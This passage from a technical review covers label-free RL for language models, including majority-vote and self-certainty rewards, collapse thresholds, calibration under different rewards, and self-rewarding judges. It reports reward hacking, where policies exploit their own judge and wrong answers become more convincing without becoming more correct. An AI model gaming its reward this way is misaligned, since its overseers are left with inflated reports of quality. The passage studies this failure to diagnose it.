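He and colleagues also varied the number of problems from 32 to 16,384 while keeping training at 600 steps. Runs with 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, and runs with 512 or more collapsed. They repeated the test with three random seeds for the three smallest sizes. Training on the 40 problems of AMC 2023, without their answers, was also stable and improved results on both AMC and AIME.

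They suggest that a small training set leads to local overfitting, while a large one changes the model's behaviour everywhere. After 600 steps, the policy trained on 32 problems had a KL divergence of 0.057 from the original model, and the one trained on 512 problems had about twice that. But a simpler explanation is that under GRPO, the policy learns nothing from a group with equal rewards. The policy trained on 32 problems soon gave consistent answers to nearly all of them, so most groups had equal rewards and the policy largely stopped moving away from the original model.

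Self-certainty scores almost never tie, so training with them has no comparable automatic stopping point. He and colleagues measured the size threshold only for majority voting, so it may not apply to other confidence rewards.

Ding's account explains why adding problems could cause collapse. A model's parameters are shared between problems, and some changes move many answers in the same direction, for example a general preference for one number or format. In Ding's simplified model, each problem has two possible answers, + and −, and the log-odds of + on problem $i$ are

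$$z_i=u_i+\lambda v$$

Here $u_i$ belongs to that problem alone, $v$ is shared by all of them, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the shared influence. If the policy gives + probability $q_i$, majority voting over three samples pushes $z_i$ by an average of

$$F(z_i)=q_i(1-q_i)(2q_i-1)$$

This is positive when the policy leans towards + and negative when it leans towards −. If half the problems lean each way with the same confidence, the pushes on $v$ cancel. Suppose the log-odds start at +0.5 and −0.5, and random sampling shifts them all up by 0.1. The problems leaning towards + then push upwards by 0.067, while the others push downwards by only 0.047. The net upward push increases the shift, which in turn increases the net push.

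This feedback works only while problems are undecided, with $q_i$ between about 0.21 and 0.79. Each problem is meanwhile moving towards its own favourite, and once its confidence leaves that range it resists the shared shift. With $N$ training problems, each problem's own parameter receives only $1/N$ of the training signal, but the shared parameter receives the signal from all of them. More problems therefore mean slower individual decisions and more time for the shared shift to grow. The critical number is roughly

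$$N_c\approx\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda^2\,\ln\!\big[F^{*}/F(a)\big]}$$

where $\delta$ is the size of the random shift that starts the process, $a$ is the initial confidence, and $F^{*}$ is the largest value of the push. Doubling $\lambda$ cuts the critical number to about a quarter. In simulations with $\lambda=0.1$ and initial log-odds of ±0.5, the threshold was about 536 problems. Below it, accuracy stayed near its initial 80%. Above it, every problem ended up with the same answer and accuracy fell to 50%, while the voting reward went to 1. (The resemblance to He and colleagues' threshold is a coincidence, since Ding chose $\lambda$ freely.)

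Ding then trained a small Transformer without labels to decide which half of a six-digit input has the larger sum. The model collapsed more often as the number of problems grew. A version whose structure cancels any shift common to all inputs never collapsed, but the collapses returned when Ding added a shared bias back. This is good evidence that a shared shift causes collapse in a small network.

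The theory is less successful at predicting particular runs. Ding used measurements of the network before RL training to predict whether it would usually collapse, and was right in 71% of cases. One network started with almost no undecided problems, which should have protected it, but it collapsed in 17 of 42 runs. Nobody has tested the theory on a pretrained language model, where the shared directions are more numerous and change during training.

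### Which models last longest

He et al. found large differences between models under majority voting. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed by step 40 and Qwen2.5-1.5B by about step 200, while a Qwen model of similar size trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs kept more than 80% of its rewards correct throughout the run. Extra size didn't help. Qwen3-1.7B-Base lasted longer than the 4-billion-parameter version, and a 3-billion-parameter Llama derivative lasted longer than the 8-billion-parameter version.

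Zhang and colleagues found in *No Free Lunch* that confidence rewards improved instruction-tuned models little or not at all. They also mixed the weights of a base model and its instruction-tuned version in different proportions. Mixtures with an initial entropy of 0.49 or more improved during training, while a mixture at 0.44 and the fully tuned model at 0.38 barely did. They conclude that a model needs high initial entropy to benefit. But mixing in the tuned weights also makes a model better at following the answer format, so the more heavily tuned models may simply have had less left to gain.

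He et al. seem to reach the opposite conclusion, since in their comparisons the base models had higher entropy and collapsed sooner. Both results can hold, because one concerns the size of the early gain and the other how long it lasts. An uncertain model has more to gain from committing to an answer, and in Ding's theory it also has more undecided problems that a shared shift can flip.

The results for Llama are harder to reconcile. Zhang, Cheng and Chu report that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct got worse immediately with every unsupervised reward they tried. They blame weak initial reasoning, and a version of Llama distilled from DeepSeek-R1 did improve modestly. But when He and colleagues used majority voting, the Instruct model lasted longest before collapsing of the Llama variants they compared. Voting compares final answers, while Zhang, Cheng and Chu's rewards depended on token probabilities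 or length, so the choice of reward may matter more here than the model's reasoning ability. Rewarding correct answers raised the Instruct model's average only from 24.9 to 26.4.

He and colleagues turn these differences into a diagnostic, the *model collapse step*. They train a model with majority voting and record the step at which fewer than 1% of responses receive the reward they would get if graded against the correct answer. Across seven models from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families, those that collapsed later gained more from ordinary training with correct answers. With settings chosen to speed up collapse, the test used 1.19 billion tokens, compared with 6.66 billion for ordinary training of all seven models.

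The idea is useful, but the evidence for it is limited. Three of the models collapsed between steps 14 and 22 and the other four between steps 112 and 195, so much of the correlation may come from the gap between the two groups. The test also needs correct answers, although He and colleagues say it does not. Their definition depends on whether a response deserved its reward, which can't be decided without knowing whether its answer was right.

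### Early stopping, small datasets and selective updates

Early stopping is the simplest remedy. Zhang, Cheng and Chu saw every unsupervised reward eventually lead to collapse, so they stopped each run at its peak validation accuracy. This keeps the early gain but doesn't remove the cause of the collapse, and it loses any improvement that longer training might have brought. It also requires some correct answers, since the reward keeps rising even after accuracy starts to fall. A few hundred labelled problems might be enough, which is still far less work than labelling the whole training set.

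Small datasets prevented collapse in He and colleagues' 600-step runs. They suit adapting a model to a specific set of unlabelled questions, but they offer little for general training, because progress stops once the policy answers its few training problems consistently. Training on a series of small sets would restart the process with each set, and neither He and colleagues nor Ding tested whether drift would build up across them.

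Lu and colleagues try to repair the reward with SIF, short for Selective Internal Feedback. It keeps self-certainty but demands broader support before it rewards a response:

1. The program sorts the tokens of each response by self-certainty, from highest to lowest, and averages the scores in ten windows of 100 tokens spread across the ranking.
2. One response beats another if it has the higher average in at least eight of the ten windows.
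3. A response earns 1 if it beats at least three-quarters of the other eligible responses to the same question, and 0 otherwise.
4. Responses shorter than 550 tokens don't take part, and a question has no effect on training if all its eligible responses earn the same reward.

With eight eligible responses, a winner must beat six of the other seven, so at most two can win and often none do. A response can no longer win just because it contains a few extremely confident passages. This matters because the most confident tokens seem to provide the worst reward signal. When Lu and colleagues rewarded only the most confident tenth of each response's tokens, accuracy rose quickly and then dropped sharply. Rewarding the least confident tenth preserved more of the gain.

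They trained three models on MATH for 115 steps and averaged accuracy over 12 mathematics and science benchmarks. The table compares SIF's final checkpoint with the best checkpoints of its rivals:

| | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24.0 | 39.2 | 24.7 |
| Intuitor (average self-certainty) | 34.5 | 43.5 | 24.9 |
| SIF | 39.2 | 45.3 | 26.2 |
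| GRPO with correct answers | 36.1 | 43.8 | 27.6 |

Simpler changes to Intuitor didn't prevent collapse. When Lu and colleagues discarded 10%, 20% or 40% of the responses at random, validation accuracy on Qwen3-1.7B still peaked at about 73% and then fell to between 0% and 15%. When they always gave a reward of 1 to the two most self-certain responses, accuracy peaked at 75.9% and ended at 6.1%. SIF's advantage therefore doesn't come just from training on fewer responses or from using 0-or-1 rewards.

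SIF clearly delays the decline, but these runs are too short to show that SIF prevents it. Between the middle and the end of training, accuracy on the training batches fell by 4.1 points with SIF and by 43.9 with Intuitor. He and colleagues' most stable majority-voting run lasted about 1,000 steps before it collapsed, nearly nine times as long as Lu and colleagues trained. The responses that SIF kept were only 2 to 5 points more accurate than the full batch, so its filter removes a modest share of the errors. Lu and colleagues do not guarantee stability.

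Their Intuitor results also vary widely. Its validation accuracy fell to zero by step 80 in one run but ended at 62.7% in another experiment. After 40 steps of training on unlabelled test questions, it still scored 75.3% on MATH-500. The size of SIF's advantage therefore depends on which run is used for comparison. He et al., by contrast, found that self-certainty was among the slowest rewards to fail. They used a learning rate a third as high and the base version of Qwen3-1.7B, and either difference could explain the slower decline.

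To counter the shared direction, Ding tested a bonus for keeping the two answers equally common across each batch. In the simplified model, this stopped the collapse without slowing progress on individual problems. In the small Transformer, it stopped the network from giving one answer to everything, but accuracy still fell to chance. Another shared direction became dominant, and the network learned a balanced rule unrelated to the task.

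### What a reference answer blocks

A reference answer breaks the feedback loop because the policy can't change the target. On the question where the policy gives a wrong answer probability 0.40 and the correct one 0.30, suppose the reward goes to the reference answer instead of the majority answer. The same formula with $\beta=1$ then raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.30 to 0.54, then 0.76, then 0.90. The policy still becomes sharper, but around the answer in the data, and its reward falls if it becomes more confident in the wrong one.

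With a correct reference, training can also undo Ding's shared shift. With labels, the average push towards the correct answer is $q(1-q)$, where $q$ is now the probability of that answer. Suppose again that the log-odds start at +0.5 and −0.5, that the policy favours the correct answer on every problem, and that a random shift raises all the log-odds by 0.1. The problems whose answer is + now push upwards by 0.229 and the others push downwards by 0.240, so the net push is downwards, against the shift. If the policy instead favoured the wrong answer on every problem, the same shift would produce an upward push of 0.240 and a downward push of 0.229, so the shift would grow at first. But training with labels also moves each problem towards its correct answer, and once the policy favours the correct answers, the net push opposes the shift. That can take a long time when the correct answer starts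 with almost no probability, because $q(1-q)$ is then close to zero.

Training with reference answers also sharpens the policy and reduces variety. In He and colleagues' runs, rewarding correct answers reduced entropy, though more slowly than majority voting did. Ding cites work on verifiable rewards in which training on small batches reinforces whichever correct approaches the policy happens to sample, and the resulting loss of variety spreads to related questions.

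A wrong reference is also as stable a target as a right one, so training will sharpen the policy around it. A reference fixes only the answer, not the reasoning before it. Kwiatkowski and colleagues gave their policies complete reference proofs to learn from, but the policies trained with the log-probability reward still cut their reasoning to a few tokens.

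## What each reward does to the model's confidence in wrong answers

A fixed reference answer keeps the policy from training on its own mistakes, but some rewards still train it to be certain when it can't tell which answer is right.

A model is *calibrated* when its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each bin $B_m$ by its share of the $N$ answers. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence $c_i$ in an answer and its outcome $o_i$, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong:

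$$\text{ECE}=\sum_m\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\big|,\qquad \text{Brier}=\frac1N\sum_i (c_i-o_i)^2$$

Lower is better for both. Suppose a model answers ten questions and gets six right:

| Confidence | ECE | Brier | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 in every answer | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 in every answer | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 in right answers, 0.1 in wrong ones | 0.10 | 0.01 | 1.0 |

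If a model gets six of ten answers right and reports 0.6 confidence in each, it has no calibration error, but its confidence doesn't show which four are wrong. Most studies therefore also report AUC, which here is the chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one.

### A question the policy can't settle

Suppose the data contain many questions that the policy can't tell apart, even by reasoning. Answer A is right for 60% of them and B for the other 40%. The policy gives A probability $q$ and B probability $1-q$, so it is calibrated when $q=0.6$.

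If the reward is the probability of the reference answer, its average is

$$0.6\,q+0.4\,(1-q)=0.4+0.2\,q$$

This is a straight line that rises all the way to $q=1$, where the policy is certain of A and wrong 40% of the time. Ordinary 0/1 rewards have the same average, so they share the problem. With the log-probability, the average reward is

$$0.6\log q+0.4\log(1-q)$$

Suppose answer A is right 60% of the time, answer B is right the other 40%, and the policy gives A probability $q$. The expected log-likelihood of the right answer, $0.6\log q+0.4\log(1-q)$, has slope $0.6/q-0.4/(1-q)$ and is highest at $q=0.6$. A confidence reward such as negative entropy, $q\log q+(1-q)\log(1-q)$, doesn't depend on how often A is right. It is lowest at $q=0.5$ and rises towards both ends, so a policy that starts at $q=0.45$ becomes certain of B.

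| Average reward | $q=0.6$ | $q=0.9$ | $q=0.99$ | Best $q$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0/1 or probability | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 1 |
| Log-probability | −0.67 | −0.98 | −1.85 | 0.6 |
| Negative entropy | −0.67 | −0.33 | −0.06 | 0 or 1 |

Only some of these rewards, therefore, inherently encourage overconfidence. Statisticians call a score *proper* if reporting the true probability gives the best average result. The logarithm and the Brier score are proper, but the plain probability isn't. Calibration does lower accuracy when the policy samples its answers. At $q=0.6$, such a policy is right 52% of the time, while one that always answers A is right 60%.

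VeriFree keeps raising the model's confidence in A because of the weight on the answer term. Unweighted fine-tuning on the reference answers pushes the log-odds of A by $0.6-q$ on average, which turns negative once $q$ passes 0.6, so training would stop there. To keep the policy from learning answers its trace doesn't support, VeriFree scales each update by the probability of the reference. This changes the average push to $0.2\,q(1-q)$, which is never negative, so training no longer stops at 0.6.

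Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, claim to prove that every policy with the highest possible 0/1 reward puts all its probability on one correct output. The claim is too strong, because any mixture of correct outputs earns the same reward. Certainty about a correct answer is also not a fault in itself, but it becomes one on questions the policy can't tell apart.

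### Answer probability, stated confidence and the trace

The derivation concerns the probability of the answer's tokens. Users more often see a stated confidence, such as "90%", which a 0/1 or likelihood reward does not directly train. A third measure is the probability the model gives to "True" when asked whether its answer is correct. *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (Hedna, Strich and colleagues, 2026) describes this measure as consistently better calibrated than stated confidence, so the same model can be well calibrated by one measure and badly calibrated by another.

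Once a reasoning trace has concluded "so it must be A", the policy gives A a probability near 1 before the answer begins. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) used the average probability of the answer tokens as a measure of confidence after 0/1 training. This measure was poorly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.36, which they attribute to the early commitment in the trace. It still separated correct answers from wrong ones better than any other method they compared on that dataset, with an AUC of 0.72.

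A policy could also match the 60/40 split by writing traces that lead to A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time, each with 99% certainty. Its answers would have the right frequencies overall, but every response would be overconfident. The single-trace log-probability reward penalises this heavily, with an expected reward of −2.2, compared with −0.67 for a policy that gives A a probability of 0.6 after every trace. JEPO averages the reference answer's probability over traces before taking the logarithm, so with many traces it would reward both policies about equally.

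### Calibration before and after 0/1 training

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some or all of the needed paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. Ma, Wen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics. In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on seven tasks, including classification, trivia and arithmetic. All three groups used GRPO or a variant of it.

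| Model and test | Confidence measure | ECE before | ECE after | AUC before | AUC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | stated | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, six other datasets | stated | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3-8B, five mathematics sets | token probability | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Qwen3-8B, five mathematics sets | stated | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
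| Qwen3-4B, seven tasks | label or yes/no probability | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.81 | 0.81 |

ECE fell on the kinds of task the models had trained on, largely because accuracy rose. When an overconfident model gets fewer answers wrong, the gap between its confidence and its accuracy shrinks. AUC fell or stayed the same, so training didn't make confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

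The HotpotQA result is worse than its ECE suggests. After training, the model was wrong 37% of the time, and its ECE and Brier score were both 0.37. Together with an AUC of 0.50, these are the scores we would expect from a model that assigns about 100% confidence to every answer. On the six other datasets, the error rate, ECE and Brier score were all 0.46.

Ma, Wen and colleagues also report that average token-based confidence on AIME 2024 rose from 0.88 to above 0.98. Across their five test sets, a measure that counts only overconfident bins rose from 0.312 to 0.362. Under their formula, this measure can't exceed ECE, but their reported values do, so they must have calculated it differently. The rise in average confidence and the fall in AUC are safer evidence.

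Xie and colleagues test the 60/40 argument most directly, because they also trained the same model on the same data with supervised fine-tuning. The data included yes-or-no questions about whether the model's own answer was correct. Fine-tuning, which uses a log loss, lowered ECE to 0.034 and raised AUC to 0.879, while GRPO left ECE at 0.135. However, Xie and colleagues tested the fine-tuned model on the same tasks it had trained on, so its calibration could be worse on unfamiliar questions.

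### Log-probability rewards and the GRPO baseline

The log-probability reward has the right optimum, but the training algorithm can keep the model from reaching it. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained Qwen3-4B to predict the results of gene-editing experiments. The model stated the probability that disabling one gene would strongly affect a given trait of the cell, and the reward was the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual result.

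| Algorithm | ECE | AUC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO | 0.040 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| PPO (uses a learned baseline) | 0.038 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| GRPO | 0.292 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation | 0.036 | 0.72 | 0.68 |

In the 60/40 case, suppose two samples state probabilities of 0.7 and 0.8 for A. If A is right, they earn −0.36 and −0.22, and if B is right, −1.20 and −1.61. On average 0.7 does better, as it should, because it gains more over 0.8 when B is right than it loses when A is right. GRPO removes this difference in size when it divides by the standard deviation. The sample at 0.8 then gets an advantage of +1 when A is right and −1 when B is right, which averages +0.2, so training moves towards 0.8. The same calculation favours 0.9 over 0.8. With this normalisation, the logarithmic reward behaves much like the linear one.

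This experiment scored stated probabilities, but the arithmetic should also apply to traces rewarded with the log-probability of a reference answer. The Meta comparison used RLOO, which avoids the problem, and Kwiatkowski and colleagues found much better perplexity with log-probability than with VeriFree or 0/1 rewards, as the derivation predicts. However, perplexity can improve because a policy has become more accurate or learned the usual style of the answers, so it isn't a measure of calibration error.

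### RLSF and other rewards without a reference

Reinforcement learning from self-feedback (RLSF) seems to contradict the derivation. In *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback*, van Niekerk, Vukovic and colleagues (2025) reward confidence and report better calibration. A frozen model writes ten responses per question, each starting with a different first token. RLSF ranks the responses by the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely tokens, measured over the answer. One version trains a reward model on these rankings, then uses it to train the policy with PPO. The other trains the policy directly on the ranked pairs with DPO.

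| Model and dataset | ECE before | RLSF with PPO | RLSF with DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2, CommonsenseQA | 0.251 | 0.196 | 0.309 |
| Gemma 2 2B, ARC Easy | 0.161 | 0.051 | 0.188 |
| Gemma 2 2B, GSM8K | 0.122 | 0.125 | 0.174 |
| Gemma 2 2B, MultiArith | 0.074 | 0.078 | 0.105 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | 0.429 | 0.419 | 0.382 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MultiArith | 0.208 | 0.184 | 0.251 |

The PPO version improved calibration in four of six cases, and the DPO version made it worse in five. The large improvement on ARC Easy is explained by Gemma's initial underconfidence, which pushing the model towards confidence should reduce. Gemma already answered 97% of those questions correctly, so overconfidence could account for at most 0.03 of its calibration error of 0.161, and the rest was underconfidence. On CommonsenseQA, Phi-2's accuracy rose by 6.7 points. If Phi-2 was overconfident to begin with, that gain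 alone could account for the 0.055 fall in its calibration error.

RLSF with PPO also differs from Intuitor in that its reward model scores the text of a response, so the policy can't raise its reward merely by concentrating its probabilities. The rankings come from a frozen model, so changes in the policy's confidence don't affect them. Van Niekerk and colleagues still warn that the method may reinforce the model's confident errors, and that repeated rounds could make this worse.

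The evidence on using self-certainty directly as the reward covers reward and accuracy rather than ECE. In one Intuitor run on Qwen3-1.7B, Lu and colleagues found that average self-certainty rose from 55.0 to 61.5 while accuracy collapsed. In one of their examples, the model lists the divisors of 284 and checks the list repeatedly but leaves out 142, even though it had earlier calculated that 284/2 is 142. The response's self-certainty rose from 93.7 at the best checkpoint to 101.6 at the last.

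*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that majority answers are wrong much more often on harder questions. Training on majority votes makes the model more confident in those answers, so its confidence is least trustworthy on the hardest problems.

*Temperature, Not Knowledge* (Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque, 2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B on its own outputs for five rounds. Accuracy hardly changed, and confidence separated right from wrong answers about as well overall as before, but confidence sharpened and the most confident answers became less reliable. Restoring the starting model's entropy after each round corrected the level of confidence almost as well as a correction fitted to labelled answers, but this works only if the starting model was calibrated. Self-training doesn't have to sharpen a model, since exact samples from the model's own distribution give an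 average gradient of zero.

### Adding a Brier term

Damani and colleagues train for calibration explicitly. In their method, RLCR, the policy writes an answer and a stated confidence $c$, and the reward is

$$R=o-(c-o)^2$$

where $o$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If an answer has a chance $p$ of being right, the best stated confidence is $p$, and the average reward is then $p^2$. In the 60/40 case, honest confidence earns 0.36 with answer A and 0.16 with answer B, so the policy should still give the more likely answer. Replacing the Brier term with the log score breaks this. Answer A with honest confidence would earn 0.6 − 0.67, or −0.07, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would earn 0.

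Leaving out the reward for correctness is worse still. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) includes a Qwen3-4B model trained on the Brier score alone. Its ECE was below 0.01, but its accuracy on competition-style mathematics was below 2%.

On HotpotQA, RLCR reduced ECE to 0.03, from 0.37 with the 0/1 reward, and lost only 0.9 points of accuracy. AUC rose to 0.69. The policy also writes a short analysis of its uncertainty before stating its confidence, but most of the improvement in ECE came from the reward. Without the analysis, RLCR's ECE was 0.09, while the model trained with 0/1 rewards still had an ECE of 0.34 when prompted to write one. On the six other datasets, RLCR's ECE was 0.21, half the untrained model's but still high. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise found that RLCR's advantage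 in ECE over a rival method did not carry over to unfamiliar datasets.

Ma, Wen and colleagues report a larger loss of accuracy. Their RLCR model averaged 56.5% on five mathematics sets, compared with 60.4% for GRPO. Most of that gap came from the prompt, because GRPO scored only 57.4% with a prompt for both an answer and a confidence score. Compared with GRPO under that prompt, RLCR did better on MATH-500 and two easier competition sets, but worse on the two AIME sets (32.8% against 40.0% on AIME 2024, a difference of about two problems).

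The reward formula may explain the pattern. At confidence $c$, a correct answer earns $1-(1-c)^2$ and a wrong one earns $-c^2$, a difference of $2c$. That difference is 1.8 at a confidence of 0.9 but only 0.2 at 0.1, so the policy has little incentive to find the right answer on hard problems, where calibrated confidence is low. Ma, Wen and colleagues avoid this in DCPO by giving the reasoning and answer tokens only the 0/1 reward and the confidence tokens only a calibration reward. DCPO averaged 60.8% with an ECE of 0.128, close to RLCR's 0.139.

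A model can also reach a low ECE by learning its average success rate. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), calibration training cut an agent's mean confidence from 0.475 to between 0.08 and 0.16, when only 5.7% of its steps succeeded. Much of the fall in ECE came from the agent learning that it usually fails, though AUC also rose by 0.05 to 0.10. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) traces a similar problem to the start of training. If a model almost always states high confidence, reinforcement learning has few low values to reward, and stated confidence stays bunched on a few numbers. In the longest run in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026), Qwen3-14B's average stated confidence stayed between 0.91 and 0.93 for 437 steps despite a Brier term, although the experimenters had done little tuning.

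All these Brier rewards need to know whether the answer was right, so they reintroduce the verifier. VeriFree's reward might replace that correctness check, since it equals the chance of an exact match with the reference answer, but it would count correct paraphrases as failures.

### Using confidence to abstain, look things up or choose an answer

Systems use a model's confidence to decide when to decline a question, pass it to a person or consult another source. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) points out that a wrong answer given with high confidence triggers none of these steps.

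Xie and colleagues tested one use of this kind on TriviaQA. The model answers from memory and looks up a document only if its confidence is below a threshold. They compared the standard Qwen3-4B, which had already been through reinforcement learning, with their fine-tuned version:

| Threshold | Standard model: share looked up | accuracy gain | Fine-tuned model: share looked up | accuracy gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
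| 0.1 | 25.0% | 9.1 | 1.6% | 0.8 |
| 0.7 | 29.0% | 10.2 | 57.6% | 18.8 |
| 0.9 | 30.6% | 10.6 | 83.5% | 19.7 |
| Always look up | 100% | 17.8 | 100% | 19.8 |

Nearly all the standard model's confidence scores are close to 0 or 1, so moving the threshold hardly affects the model and can't make it more cautious. Looking up the quarter of questions selected by these scores is still useful, and the two models gain similar amounts when each looks up about 20% of the questions. The fine-tuned model gets 95% of the possible gain when it looks up 58% of the questions.

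Recalibrating the scores afterwards wouldn't fully solve this. It can spread them out again, but if the correction preserves their order, any wrong answers that ranked above right ones will still do so. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* notes that such a correction doesn't change how many questions a model can answer at a given error rate.

Choosing among several samples also depends on whether confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. Damani and colleagues weighted each vote by the RLCR model's stated confidence, which beat both a plain majority vote and votes weighted by the probability of the response. In *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026), by contrast, the probability of "True" had an AUC of 0.47, slightly worse than chance. The paper links this to earlier evidence that reinforcement learning damages calibration.

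None of these tests used a model trained on self-certainty or majority votes, so we can only infer that those rewards remove the usable signal. The inference is strong for voting, because disagreement between samples is normally a sign that an answer is doubtful, and training on the majority answer removes that disagreement whether or not the answer is right. It is less clear for self-certainty, because RLSF shows that some underconfident models can benefit from a push towards confidence. Measuring AUC at the best and final checkpoints of an Intuitor run would show whether self-certainty can still separate right answers from wrong ones after training.

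## Models that grade their own answers

In self-judgement, the policy judges its own answer in a second pass, with the whole answer in the prompt, and the verdict is the reward. The policy may detect its mistakes this way. But the verdict depends on the answer's text, so the policy can also increase its reward by making its answers more convincing without making them more correct.

Researchers sometimes use the term "self-rewarding" for confidence rewards too. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) gives theoretical guarantees for self-rewarding training, but its reward is the log-probability of the response.

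### The self-rewarding loop

The loop comes from Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*. They fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of grading, keeping only gradings that ranked answers as people had. A round of the loop then runs like this:

1. A fixed model writes new prompts that resemble the human-written ones.
2. The policy writes four answers to each prompt.
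3. The policy grades each answer out of 5, with points for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. It does this three times, and the program averages the grades.
4. The program pairs the highest-graded answer, $y^+$, with the lowest-graded one, $y^-$, and drops the prompt if they tie.
5. The policy trains on the pairs, and the updated policy answers and grades in the next round.

Training uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which minimises

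$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_t(y^+\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_t(y^-\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

where $\pi_t$ is the policy at the start of the round, $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ is 0.1. The loss falls as the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one. Only the order of the grades matters, so a judge that adds a point to every answer does no harm until the answers start to tie at 5.

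| | Before the loop | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins against GPT-4 Turbo, AlpacaEval 2 | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| Average answer length | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |
| Agreement with human rankings of answer pairs | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Mathematics, code and reasoning, MT-Bench (out of 10) | 3.83 | 4.05 | 4.17 |
| GSM8K | 60.3% | 59.3% | 57.7% |

The win rate doubled, but the answers also became more than twice as long, and GPT-4, which judged them, may have favoured longer answers. Yuan and colleagues did their own comparison without knowing which model wrote each answer, and also preferred the later models. That test covered only 50 prompts, and people can favour longer answers too.

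The judge reportedly improves along with the policy, but most of its improvement came before the self-training loop began. Training on grading examples raised its agreement with human rankings from 65.1% to 78.7%, and two rounds of self-training then added 3 points. The judge was also very sensitive to its instructions. With a different five-point prompt, the model that had seen no grading examples agreed with human rankings only 26.6% of the time, compared with 65.1% under the original prompt.

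Reasoning hardly improved in Yuan and colleagues' experiments, which they attribute to the small amount of mathematics in their prompts. To address this, *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) has the policy judge one reasoning step at a time. Another successor, Meta-Rewarding, also has the model grade its own judgements and trains it on those grades. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, the aim was to prevent the reward exploitation that can follow when a judge stops improving. Much of the other work from 2025 and 2026 tries to keep the grades reliable by using something outside the policy.

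### When checking is easier than answering

Self-grading is most likely to work when an answer is hard to find but easy to check. In the Countdown puzzle, the player combines given numbers to reach a target, such as making 49 from 3, 8 and 25. There are 7,680 ways to order four numbers and choose the operations and brackets, but checking that 25 + 3 × 8 = 49 takes two steps.

He and colleagues trained the 1.7- and 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base models on 4,000 of these puzzles. The policy solved each puzzle and then judged its solution correct or incorrect, and that verdict became the reward. Other runs used an entropy reward or the true labels. Both models reached higher validation accuracy with self-verification than with the entropy reward.

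Around step 200, the verdicts became less accurate, which He and colleagues interpret as the policy trying to exploit its own judge. Accuracy then recovered and stayed above 50%. This is weak evidence that the judge works, because a judge that accepts every answer is right 60% of the time when 60% of the answers are correct. The share of truly correct solutions kept rising throughout, which is better evidence that the training worked.

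How well the method worked depended heavily on the prompt and on instruction tuning. The 1.7-billion-parameter base model learned with only one of two verification prompts, while the instruction-tuned version learned with both. The instruction-tuned version started above 60% accuracy, which was higher than the base model's final score, and finished above 80%.

A program can check Countdown solutions perfectly, so the task doesn't need self-grading. An argument about contract law is harder to grade, because finding its flaw may take as much knowledge as writing a good one. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) finds that a model's skill as a prompted judge closely follows its reasoning ability, especially in mathematics and code. A policy that is weak at a task will therefore probably be a weak judge of it.

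### Wrong answers that become more convincing

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) shows that when a judge accepts many wrong answers, training on its judgements can raise the pass rate without improving accuracy. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy answered GSM8K problems in a format that left no room for reasoning, which kept its accuracy near 20%. It then judged its own answers without a reference and was trained with DPO to prefer accepted answers over rejected ones. After two rounds, the judge's pass rate had risen from 0.72 to 0.94, while accuracy had gone from 0.209 to 0.202. In a five-round run, the pass rate stayed near 0.9 and accuracy didn't change significantly.

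If $p$ is the pass rate, $a$ the accuracy, $f$ the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts and $m$ the share of correct answers that it rejects, then

$$p-a=(1-a)\,f-a\,m$$

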